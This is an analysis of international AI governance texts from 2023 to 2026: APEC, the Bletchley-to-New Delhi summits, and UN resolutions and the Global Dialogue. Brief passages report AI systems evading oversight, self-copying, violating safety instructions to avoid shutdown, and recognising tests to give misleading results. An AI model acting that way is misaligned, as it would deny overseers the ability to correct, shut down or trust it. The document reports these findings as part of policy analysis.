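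Taiwan's delegation said that China had hoped for agreement on the APEC leaders' text that evening but had not got it. 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), a Taiwanese report, says that the main disputes concerned concepts, names and words, including "AI" and "SI" (presumably superintelligence). The delegation warned against reading the dispute simply as a confrontation between the United States and China, because many economies had differing views. It added that APEC talks can go to the last minute in any year.

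Business leaders went further than the governments. On 18 November, participants in the APEC business summit called for a "responsible, safe, controllable" system for AI that would also promote innovation, according to Москва 24's *Участники саммита АТЭС в Китае призвали создать безопасную систему управления ИИ*. They planned to present the text to the leaders the next day. TASS's *APEC economies support use of AI by small businesses* quotes the same text's passage on keeping AI technologies "controllable and reliable", but attributes it to the APEC economies, which had not adopted it.

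### What the leaders adopted

The leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook on 19 November. According to 聯合新聞網, Reuters cited an informed source who said that the host had chosen "Outlook" instead of the customary "Declaration". Xinhua, China's state news agency, still reported that the leaders had adopted a declaration, and APEC (2026) lists the text under "Leaders' Declaration" on its website.

ABC Color reported that, on AI, the APEC leaders' text contained only praise for APEC's efforts to "advance discussions". This is nearly right for the English version, whose three paragraphs on innovation use the abbreviation "AI" only in the title of the AI Initiative. The rest of the passage refers to "digital and emerging technologies", for which the leaders support "responsible approaches" and a "secure innovation ecosystem".

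ABC Color's summary leaves out one relevant phrase. The leaders list data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes" as potential risks. Instead of "digital and emerging technologies", the Chinese version has "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", as does the Russian quotation in Вести.ru's *Лидеры АТЭС призвали бороться с мошенничеством и злоупотреблениями ИИ*. Both translations may come from an earlier English draft that named AI, or the Russian reporters may have translated the Chinese. Since APEC works in English, the delegations probably negotiated the version without "AI".

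Both versions reach level 1, like the G7's equally unspecific "potential misuse" at Charlevoix in 2018.

The change from "unsafe development" to "deliberate misuse" matters more than the missing abbreviation because it shifts the clause's focus from the companies that build AI and the governments that supervise them to criminals. Every government can promise to oppose criminals without asking anything of its own industry.

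### Whether the employment statement is China's proposal renamed

On the same day, the leaders also adopted a statement on how digital and emerging technologies can support employment and prosperity. Several details suggest that it could be China's proposal under a new name.

The statement repeats the proposal's three sectors (health care, education and energy) and also includes well-being and digital access, as the proposal did. China's other proposals also match adopted documents. APEC's account of 16 November mentions a Chinese framework on digital trade and a Chinese proposal on regional connections, and the leaders approved a text on each. The employment statement is the only obvious counterpart to the AI proposal.

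The wording is stronger evidence. APEC's 2025 AI Initiative describes its members as "uniquely positioned to harness the strategic potential of AI" (APEC, 2025). The English text of the employment statement describes them as "well positioned" to realise the potential of "the digital economy and digital and emerging technologies" (APEC, 2026). Both sentences then list similar aims. The Initiative's last aim is to "empower our people and businesses", according to the copy on the Japanese foreign ministry's website. The 2026 list ends with the same words, followed by a clause about APEC's long-term vision. The drafters evidently started from a sentence about AI and took "AI" out.

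The statement's phrases "digital and emerging technologies literacy" and "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" also look like results of the same substitution. Hardly anyone would write either phrase from scratch, whereas "AI literacy" is a common term.

This shows that the statement is based at least partly on a text on AI, but that text could be the 2025 Initiative rather than China's proposal. There is also some evidence for a separate origin. Employment does not appear in the reports of the proposal, and APEC's members had already agreed on results in human resources during the year. The leaders also assigned the follow-up to APEC's human resources working group rather than its digital economy group, which the Chengdu forum had asked to continue the talks on AI.

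The adopted statement is therefore most likely a renamed and rewritten version of the proposal, but nothing public confirms this. It contains nothing about unsafe development. The full Chinese text, APEC's *亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026), mentions safety only in connection with health at work. The statement is at level 0.

### Comparison with the AI Initiative of 2025

The APEC AI Initiative was also proposed by the summit's host, South Korea. MLex's *APEC leaders approve South Korea-proposed AI Initiative* reported that leaders approved it in Gyeongju. According to EconoTimes, its priorities include "secure, accessible and reliable" AI ecosystems, workforce preparation, capacity building and investment in infrastructure. NCAPEC's *APEC Korea 2025 Conclusion and APEC China 2026* (2025) also lists AI capacity and conditions for investment among the Initiative's aims. Judging by these summaries,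 the Initiative is at level 1.

The leaders therefore had little safety content to lose in 2026, but they stopped naming AI openly as a subject, which gives the next host a worse starting point. In 2027, a drafter who wants a clause on testing AI models can copy "AI" from the 2025 text, but another delegation can point to the newer wording. The 2025 Initiative, however, remains in force as a programme until 2030, and the leaders commended it in Shenzhen.

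The United States had the same president at both summits and joined the consensus both times, so a general American refusal to discuss AI in APEC cannot explain the change. The dispute over the terms "AI" and "SI" may explain it better, since a phrase with neither term lets each side keep using its own.

### Why training and skills clauses survive

In the employment statement, the leaders promise to expand digital skills training, retraining and vocational courses. They set no budget, number of trainees or deadline. Good training is expensive, but the promise requires almost no new spending, because each government decides how much to spend and can count programmes it was already running.

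The leaders also adapt the promise to "varying levels" of knowledge across the region and encourage the use of new technology in employment services only "where appropriate". Vietnam and the United States can therefore carry out the same commitment in very different ways, and neither has to report that the other did it wrong.

The invented clause on testing has none of these advantages. It would affect a few large companies, most of them in the United States and China, and would give each government information about the other's most capable systems. Identifiable firms with access to ministers would bear the burden, while everyone would share the benefit of a lower chance of an accident or attack. Training, by contrast, requires nobody to stop doing anything, and labour ministries, universities and technology companies can all expect to gain something from it.

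This also explains why the weak clauses can get the stronger administrative support. The final paragraph of the employment statement's Chinese text assigns a working group to carry out the statement and puts the results in an annual report by senior officials. The Outlook's sentence on misuse has no responsible body and no report. Delegations drafting by consensus will accept follow-up when the activity threatens nobody, and an official at APEC's secretariat can then show progress every year.

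### The case for a weak common text

A weak text may still be better than none. In APEC, a joint text gives American and Chinese officials a reason to keep meeting. A host that insisted on a strong safety clause could end up with only a chair's statement, which would commit the other governments to nothing. Governments can also make vague wording more precise later, once they trust each other more or an accident has changed their minds. Shared work on skills and data at least helps their officials get to know one another before then.

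The argument has two weaknesses. First, drafters copy omissions as readily as commitments, so one weak text can weaken the next, as the disappearance of "AI" between 2025 and 2026 suggests. Second, rivals may keep meeting even when a text fails. APEC's leaders issued no common declaration in 2018, but in 2020 they agreed on the Putrajaya Vision 2040, the long-term plan they cited again in Shenzhen. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia also held their own meeting in Shenzhen on the day the Outlook was adopted, so their contact did not depend on its wording.

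APEC's meetings seem more useful for AI safety than its leaders' text. In Chengdu, members agreed to hold policy dialogues on AI when APEC's digital economy group meets, and to remain open to new developments in the field. American and Chinese officials could raise the testing of frontier models in those dialogues without first agreeing on wording.

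## How host governments changed the subject of the AI summits

The host of an AI summit invites whom it likes, writes the first draft, and can open the result for signature even if some guests refuse, whereas in APEC every member has to accept the same text. The first four summits were at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Over that time the main subject moved from the dangers of frontier AI to the spread of AI through economies and public services. The hosts had the power to make this change, but the number of signatories also tripled, which could have weakened the texts even if no host wanted that.

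### What a host controls

The host government chooses the summit's name. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". Other governments consider the name when deciding which ministry prepares for the summit, and a science ministry with a model-testing institute will ask for different clauses in the final text than an economy ministry will.

The host also decides who attends. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Britain capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, mostly those with more advanced AI capabilities, while France hosted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS judged that the larger crowd made consensus much harder but helped France attract investors.

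Working groups collect proposals months before the leaders arrive, and a subject without a group has nobody to draft text on it. France had five groups and involved more than 700 stakeholders in them, according to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Their themes, listed in Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), were AI that serves the public interest, jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and the global governance of AI. Anyone who wanted to discuss models that help build weapons had to do so under "trust" or "governance".

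The first draft matters even more at a summit than in a consensus body, because the host can reject an amendment and go without a country's signature. PYMNTS reported that a British government source complained about wording in the Paris statement that the United Kingdom could not amend.

Finally, the host can announce deals alongside the summit statement. France announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments in Paris. A host with deals that large can call the summit a success whatever the statement contains, so it has less reason to fight for a difficult clause.

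No host controls what its guests say on stage, though, or whether they sign.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain convened the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The aim also suited Britain, which launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and hoped governments would have models tested in Britain.

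Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration says that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, along with "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

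The declaration's promises are weaker than its warnings. Governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and the qualifier "as appropriate" would limit that clause to safety level 2. They also resolved, without that qualifier, to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, which narrowly raises the declaration to level 3.

The text already mentioned access to AI. The signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries "strengthen AI capacity building" and asked for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. These clauses took up a few lines in a document mostly about risk.

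### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit, with Britain as co-chair. Before it opened, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak published a joint article in which safety had become one of three themes, "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", according to KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. In his closing remarks, Yoon called for a balance between the risks and opportunities of AI, Asia Business Daily reported.

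The Seoul summit produced a declaration by leaders, with an annex on safety science, and a longer statement by ministers. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts. Ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration. They did not name a specific hazard in it, but they backed the work of AI safety institutes and cooperation among those institutes, which counts as level 3 under the rule on specialised bodies.

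Twenty-seven countries and the EU adopted the ministers' statement, the most detailed summit text on risk up to February 2026. The ministers recognised that a model could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. They also described models that "evade human oversight" by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. This description of how loss of control could begin is more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

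Governments also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The ministers' statement is also at level 3 because it sets a task with a date.

Safety remained a theme alongside the two new ones, innovation and inclusivity. The ministers wrote six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. They promised small firms, start-ups and universities easier access to AI resources under innovation, and education and joint research with developing countries under inclusivity.

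### Paris, February 2025

France, with India as co-chair, wanted a different kind of meeting. According to CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, and the "action" in the summit's name meant adopting AI. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that France presented the event as AI's equivalent of the annual UN climate conferences, which almost every country attends. The press kit promised to move the debate "from science fiction to reality". The summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to the newsletter Transformer's report *Leaked*.

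Reports disagree on the number of signatories because governments kept joining. The first list had 57 countries, with Estonia listed twice. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives a later count of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The first list also includes organisations that had not been counted as signatories at any earlier summit, such as the university Sciences Po and the company Hugging Face.

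The strongest sentence on risk in the Paris statement, which Digital Watch reproduces, is a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". The signatories did not say what harm they meant or what they would do about it, so the rule on doubtful cases puts the statement at level 1. A more generous coder could treat the promise as a commitment on a specific hazard, because people do misuse AI to deceive voters. The word "safe" appears in two lists of adjectives, and "safety" is one item in a list that also includes linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

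The signatories were more specific about access and industry. Nine countries founded a platform for public interest AI to support capacity-building projects. Others welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. The statement omits the thresholds that governments, including France, had promised in Seoul to prepare for this summit, an omission Transformer pointed out.

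The drafters cut some safety content. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025), written for the news service MLex, describes an early draft in which governments committed to "a clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final statement, they only "note" those commitments. Hersey also reports that the drafters removed a mention of the work of the network of AI safety institutes.

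The statement's wording was weakened well before the leaders met. The draft that Transformer obtained, dated 30 January, already has the weaker wording and is almost identical to the final text. EU member states approved the EU's endorsement on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The leaders in Paris could sign the statement or refuse it, but they had little opportunity to change it.

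### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign

The United States declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette noted. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In a speech giving the general American position, Vice President JD Vance told the summit he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

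A more specific report in the Times, relayed by RUSI, said that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text does not mention existential risk, but it refers to a discussion on AI and the environment and to UN General Assembly resolutions. If the report is right, France overruled the United States on two subjects France cared about. It could have done the same on existential risk, since the United States was not going to sign anyway.

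The United Kingdom gave almost the opposite reason. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from a member of the House of Lords, wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt it did not give "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

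Many people doubted this explanation at the time. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Downing Street had to deny it was following Washington. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that the United Kingdom should strongly consider staying out if the United States did.

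The British position a year later gives more reason to doubt the official reason. In New Delhi, the United Kingdom and the United States both endorsed a declaration that is less specific about global governance than the Paris statement and does not mention national security. British priorities may have changed, but the two decisions fit a wish to stay close to Washington better than they fit the official reason.

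### France's industrial interest

France had a company to promote in Mistral, which was founded in 2023 and was Europe's best-known developer of large language models. France's public investment bank was among its early investors. Just before the summit, Macron urged viewers on French television to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Support for Mistral had already affected French policy. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU's AI Act govern the makers of general-purpose models through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Kraus connects this proposal with Mistral's rise. Macron argued in December that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. In February 2024, France accepted the Act, which still included legal duties for general-purpose models.

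At the Paris summit, Macron also promoted France's nuclear power, telling investors that it could supply new data centres. According to CSIS, he said, "here we just 'plug baby, plug!'" He described the European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. CSIS notes that he left out safety and fundamental rights, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020.

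All this makes an industrial motive very likely, but the aim was probably to attract investment rather than to spare Mistral a burden. A non-binding statement could not have imposed one, and France had signed the Bletchley Declaration in the same month that it fought the AI Act. The French government seems to have accepted warnings about catastrophe when another country was the host. When France hosted, investors attended, and a summit on how AI might escape human control would have made it harder to sell them sites for data centres.

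Macron also spoke in favour of regulation at the summit, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward", according to the BBC. The retreat extended beyond France. Hersey reports that the European Commission dropped its proposed directive on AI liability on the day of Vance's speech, just after announcing a large investment plan in Paris.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India built on the French approach. Hersey reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had already called for open-source systems at the Paris summit and said that governments must "democratize technology". The Hans India's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* describes the 2026 summit's purpose as "real-world impact rather than abstract capability".

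The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven themes, which India called *chakras*:

- human capital
- access for social empowerment
- the trustworthiness of AI systems
- energy efficiency
- AI in science
- the democratisation of AI resources
- economic growth and social good

Ninety countries endorsed it, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries included the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

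The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". Its strongest sentence on the subject begins by "noting that deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This resembles a sentence from Bletchley, where governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of actions to address them, "especially urgent". If the Indian drafters started from that sentence, they changed "risks" to "security aspects" and "urgent" to "important", and removed the reference to actions.

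The rest of the sentence recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". This leaves the choice of precautions largely to companies, whereas the ministers in Seoul had acknowledged their own role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models. The declaration is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

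The one concrete item under the security heading is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform for technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices. It could reduce safety risks by giving a government without a testing institute a ready-made method for checking a model, for example before a hospital uses it. But the signatories only "recognize" the platform's development, call it "voluntary and non-binding", and do not say which dangers the tools should detect. The declaration is at level 1.

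Some press reports made the declaration sound more specific than it is. Dawn wrote that it "struck a cautious tone on AI safety risks". Dawn's examples were misinformation, surveillance and new pathogens, none of which the declaration mentions.

The main clauses on access concern a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI and a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy. The participants only "take note of" both, so India didn't get firm commitments on its own priorities either. Analysts had expected this because the summit's focus was broad and the promises at earlier summits were vague, according to Malay Mail (2026).

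As in Paris, officials had settled the wording before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, contains the same two paragraphs on security as the text the summit produced nine days later.

### Testing the explanation

The summits with the most signatories produced the weakest texts on risk, as the table shows. The third column lists how many of the 28 Bletchley countries also endorsed each later text.

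| Text | Endorsed by | Bletchley countries among them | Strongest phrase on risk | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 28 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 3 |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 10 | "the broad range of risks from AI" | 3 |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 25 | "evade human oversight" | 3 |
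| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 22 on the first list | "risks of AI to information integrity" | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 26 | "potential security aspects" | 1 |

Wider membership alone could explain this. In the illustrative model of consensus drafting above, if each country accepts a clause with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them accept it is 0.75 with 28 countries and 0.40 with 90. A host that wants every country to sign will drop a clause that any of them rejects.

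The third column is evidence against this explanation. Every Bletchley country except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so 26 governments endorsed both "catastrophic harm" at Bletchley and "security aspects" in New Delhi. They could still agree on stronger words, at least among themselves. The newcomers could have objected, but neither Hersey nor Transformer attributes any of the cuts in Paris to a developing country. Bletchley's members already included several developing countries, as well as China.

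Seoul provides a second comparison, between two texts issued under the same hosts in the same week. The ministers' statement has nearly three times as many signatories as the leaders' text, although China, Brazil and Ireland did not join it. Yet it is the stronger text and far more specific about hazards, though ministers usually go into more detail than leaders.

The power of the United States probably mattered more than the number of members. Besides existential risk, American officials reportedly objected in Paris to multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity, the environment and the UN. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the UN or use the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "environment", although it discusses AI's demand for energy and natural resources. India may have written it so that Washington could sign. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told reporters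 that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Dawn.

France most likely changed the subject, since it chose the name, the themes and the guests, and its draft no longer included a follow-up on safety by the time the summit began. India kept the new subject, and the wish for an American signature then limited what could be said about it. Wider membership made it harder to return to hazards but did not cause the change.

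The evidence that hosts changed the summits' subject is limited, because other things changed at the same time. Between Seoul and Paris, Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American investors, and the EU shifted its focus towards competitiveness. If Britain had hosted in February 2025, it too might have produced a weaker text than it did in 2023. A host country's identity also explains little on its own, since France, under the same president who hosted the 2025 summit, published a declaration in November 2026 that included loss-of-control tests.

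### The case for wider subjects

Defenders of the Paris summit see the change of subject as an achievement. eTrade for all acknowledges that the missing American and British signatures could look like a diplomatic failure, but calls the summit a success that brought "much-needed clarity" to the debate by moving it from AI safety to innovation and the public good.

The best argument for changing the subject is that it drew more governments to the summits. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, seven were on the first list of signatories in Paris and twelve endorsed the text in New Delhi. A government whose schools lack electricity has little reason to send a minister to discuss self-replicating models, but may well send one to discuss cheaper computing power and translation into local languages. Once there, the minister also hears about the dangers. In Paris, according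 to CSIS, some of the roughly 100 side events dealt with loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, whose first International AI Safety Report had come out a week before the summit, was a constant presence at these events and discussed the risks of the most powerful models.

This is a good reason to add subjects, but it does not require removing safety. At Bletchley, governments covered both capacity building and catastrophic harm in one document. In Seoul, they gave innovation and inclusivity their own headings and also made the safety section more detailed. The French and Indian hosts could have kept two paragraphs on hazards alongside the new clauses on access. Some governments might have refused to sign such a text, but two important governments also declined to sign France's 2025 statement.

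The breadth of the agenda also hurt the summit series itself. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end, because they had produced so little and other bodies already worked on many of the same issues.

### Switzerland in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028

Switzerland is to host the next summit in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is to host the 2028 summit. Little is publicly known about either agenda. Past signatures do not help predict them, because both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the texts from Paris and New Delhi.

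The New Delhi Declaration also leaves Switzerland no unfinished work on safety, since it does not mention a next summit or set any task for one. The ministers in Seoul had left France a task, which France could be criticised for dropping. A Swiss draft on frontier risks would therefore have to return to the Seoul text for its wording. Switzerland's choice of working groups will probably be the first public sign of whether it intends to do that.

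## Why developing countries put capacity building first at the United Nations

At the UN General Assembly, no host government can decide alone who attends or what is discussed, and more than two thirds of the 193 members belong to the Group of 77, the main negotiating group of developing countries. The best evidence of what member governments want from AI talks comes from the consultations for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

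### How the UN put the question and who answered

The groups may have disagreed less than this result suggests. On the form, which the OECD (2026) reproduces in its submission, respondents could select up to four of seven themes as "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". They were not asked to rank the themes, so "first" presumably means the theme that the most members of a group selected. If 90 per cent of governments had selected capacity building and 88 per cent safety, capacity building would still have come first. ITU gives no counts, so the real gap could be that small or much larger.

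The form also asked what each respondent's own organisation would work on. A telecoms ministry in a country without an AI industry can run training courses, but it has no frontier developer to supervise. Its choice may therefore reflect its job rather than how dangerous it thinks AI is. The safety option was a vague stock phrase, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Human oversight was part of a different option, so a government worried about loss of control could have selected that one instead.

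If each government sent at most one submission, governments wrote no more than 193 of the 1,500, or 13 per cent. Civil society, companies and individuals from every UN regional group also contributed, according to a United Nations notice (2026). So did lobby groups such as CCIA (2026), a technology industry association in Washington, which wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments".

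ITU does not separate rich governments from poor ones either. It is reasonable to infer that developing countries produced the result, given their large majority in the UN and the texts they have supported there. But some rich governments probably selected capacity building too, because they pay for it or hope to sell equipment along with it.

The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil society submission, called for agreed definitions of "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should accept. Some people in developing countries evidently want limits that their governments did not put first, so the ranking does not show a split between North and South.

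### The UN texts of 2024 and 2025

Governments had already written a similar priority into UN texts. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States in March and the other by China in July. Both passed without a vote, and each country supported the other's resolution.

The American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, 78/265, encourages states to promote testing and risk reduction before developers release a system, and to give users and outside researchers a way to report incidents. It also calls on states to stop using systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. Yet the operative part, which sets out what states will do, opens with the Assembly resolving to close the AI divide, and the promotion of safe AI comes second. American diplomats needed the consent of a membership made up mostly of developing countries, and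 this order seems to have been one of the concessions they made to get it.

The Chinese resolution, 78/311, uses the same three adjectives, but most of its operative text is about capacity building. It encourages training, joint research, knowledge sharing, and an open business environment that does not discriminate between countries.

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital technology. They promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and asked standards bodies to work on AI standards that uphold safety. To build capacity, they promised partnerships for training and for access to open models, data and computing power, and asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding.

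Resolution 79/325 then set up the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Another United Nations page reproduces the resolution's list of themes for the Dialogue. The item on safety is nine words long: "the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems". The item on capacity is about four times as long and far more practical. It mentions existing UN programmes, access to applications, high-performance computing and the skills to use it, and is the only item that names developing countries.

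| Text | Main clause on safety | Main clause on capacity | Military uses | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Encourages testing before release and the reporting of incidents | Resolves to close the AI divide | Excluded | 1 |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Encourages training, joint research and shared knowledge | Excluded | 1 |
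| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Asks for AI standards that uphold safety | Promises partnerships and asks for funding options | Left to the Pact for the Future, the wider text to which the Compact belongs | 1 |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Makes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI a theme of the Dialogue | Makes computing power, skills and access a theme | Excluded | 1 |

The score for Resolution 78/265 is debatable. The resolution's procedures are more concrete than anything in the other three texts, but it does not tie them to a specific hazard, such as help with a biological weapon. A coder who accepted "incidents" as a hazard could give it level 2. The score could not go higher, because the Assembly only encourages these steps.

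Leaving out military uses makes consensus easier for states with large armies. It also excludes one of the dangers that countries without an AI industry have most reason to fear, which is that other states could use AI weapons against them. Secretary-General António Guterres still raised the subject in Geneva, where he called for global governance of AI and again urged controls on autonomous weapons, as Tanner and colleagues report.

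### What the UN scientific panel found

Resolution 79/325 created a panel that has since described hazards in far more detail than any of the four texts, so the resolution's safety level indicates little about what followed. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. Its first findings appeared five days before the Dialogue, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

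The panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13, so the two countries accounted for 88 per cent. Private firms developed 91 per cent of these models, so companies make most decisions about safeguards and release.

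The UN panel says that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and giving misleading results, which makes testing a less reliable way for governments to check them. The panel adds that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety evaluations themselves, and that government experts mostly see the data those companies choose to share.

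The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase also used by the UN's climate science panel. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the panel's work on evidence.

The restraint protects the panel, whose members come from countries including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. If the panel recommended licences for frontier models, for example, a government that opposed licences would have a reason to attack its science. But the panel does not always follow the rule. It writes that national and regional AI safety institutes "may help to build capacity", that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that AI agents are a change that "demands action". These statements amount to recommendations, though governments can easily ignore them because they set no deadline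 and don't specify who should act.

The drawback of this restraint is that each government can pick the findings that suit it. A delegation that wants computing power can quote the 75 per cent figure, and one that wants limits on autonomous systems can quote the passage on control. The panel's evidence is relevant to both aims and helps test the three main arguments for putting capacity first.

### Access as the larger gain

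A government whose citizens barely use AI can argue that its people lose more by going without it than they would from its failures. One of the panel's examples of the potential gains is India, where AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and thousands of at-risk patients have avoided blindness. Meanwhile, 2.2 billion people are offline, according to ITU.

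Self-interest points the same way, because a small country keeps the gains from access but shares the gains from global safety with everyone else. Suppose that a million dollars spent on access brings a country benefits worth *B*. The same million spent on making frontier models safer would prevent expected losses worth *D* across the world, of which the country would have suffered a share *s*. It does better by spending on access whenever

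*B* > *sD*

If *s* is 1 per cent, safety spending must achieve more than 100 times as much as access spending before the country would choose it out of self-interest.

This argument explains how developing countries spend their AI budgets better than it explains what they support in negotiated texts. A clause on testing frontier models costs Peru or Kenya almost nothing, because the tests would take place in California or Hangzhou. Either government could spend its whole AI budget on access and still support the clause. The formula also applies to some rich countries. The share *s* is small for Finland and Norway too, but their leaders launched the September 2026 call for control of frontier models.

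Access also leads to benefits less reliably than the argument assumes. Screening in India worked because a network of care already existed to treat the patients it identified. The panel distinguishes access from adoption, in which people build AI into their work, and from diffusion, in which AI spreads across firms and regions. A country can gain access without reaching the other two stages, and where skills, data and institutions are missing, availability alone has had "limited, uneven or harmful results". Access can also bring hazards, because models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, so the same model may be less safe for a clinic in rural Ethiopia than for one in Ohio.

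The argument therefore makes a good case for capacity, and a poor one for access alone or for leaving protection until later.

### Skills and institutions as a condition of safety

Many governments could not implement a strong safety clause if they signed one. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The OECD links gaps in AI governance in poorer economies to shortages of skills, data, computing power and money. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting where participants reported that many Pacific island countries still have no data protection framework. A promise by such a country to audit AI agents would have very little effect.

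Countries without this expertise also have little say in the rules. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN advisory body, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and concluded that "whole parts of the world" had been left out of the talks. According to the report, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

This is the strongest of the three arguments, but it applies only to some kinds of capacity. The panel distinguishes between infrastructure, talent, and the ability of public bodies to understand and regulate AI. A data centre adds infrastructure and a coding course adds talent, but neither helps a regulator judge whether a hospital's new AI system is safe. Resolution 79/325 mentions computing, applications and "related skills" but not regulators or testers. Recipient governments are also likely to prefer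 help that voters can see, while donors are likely to prefer help that creates customers.

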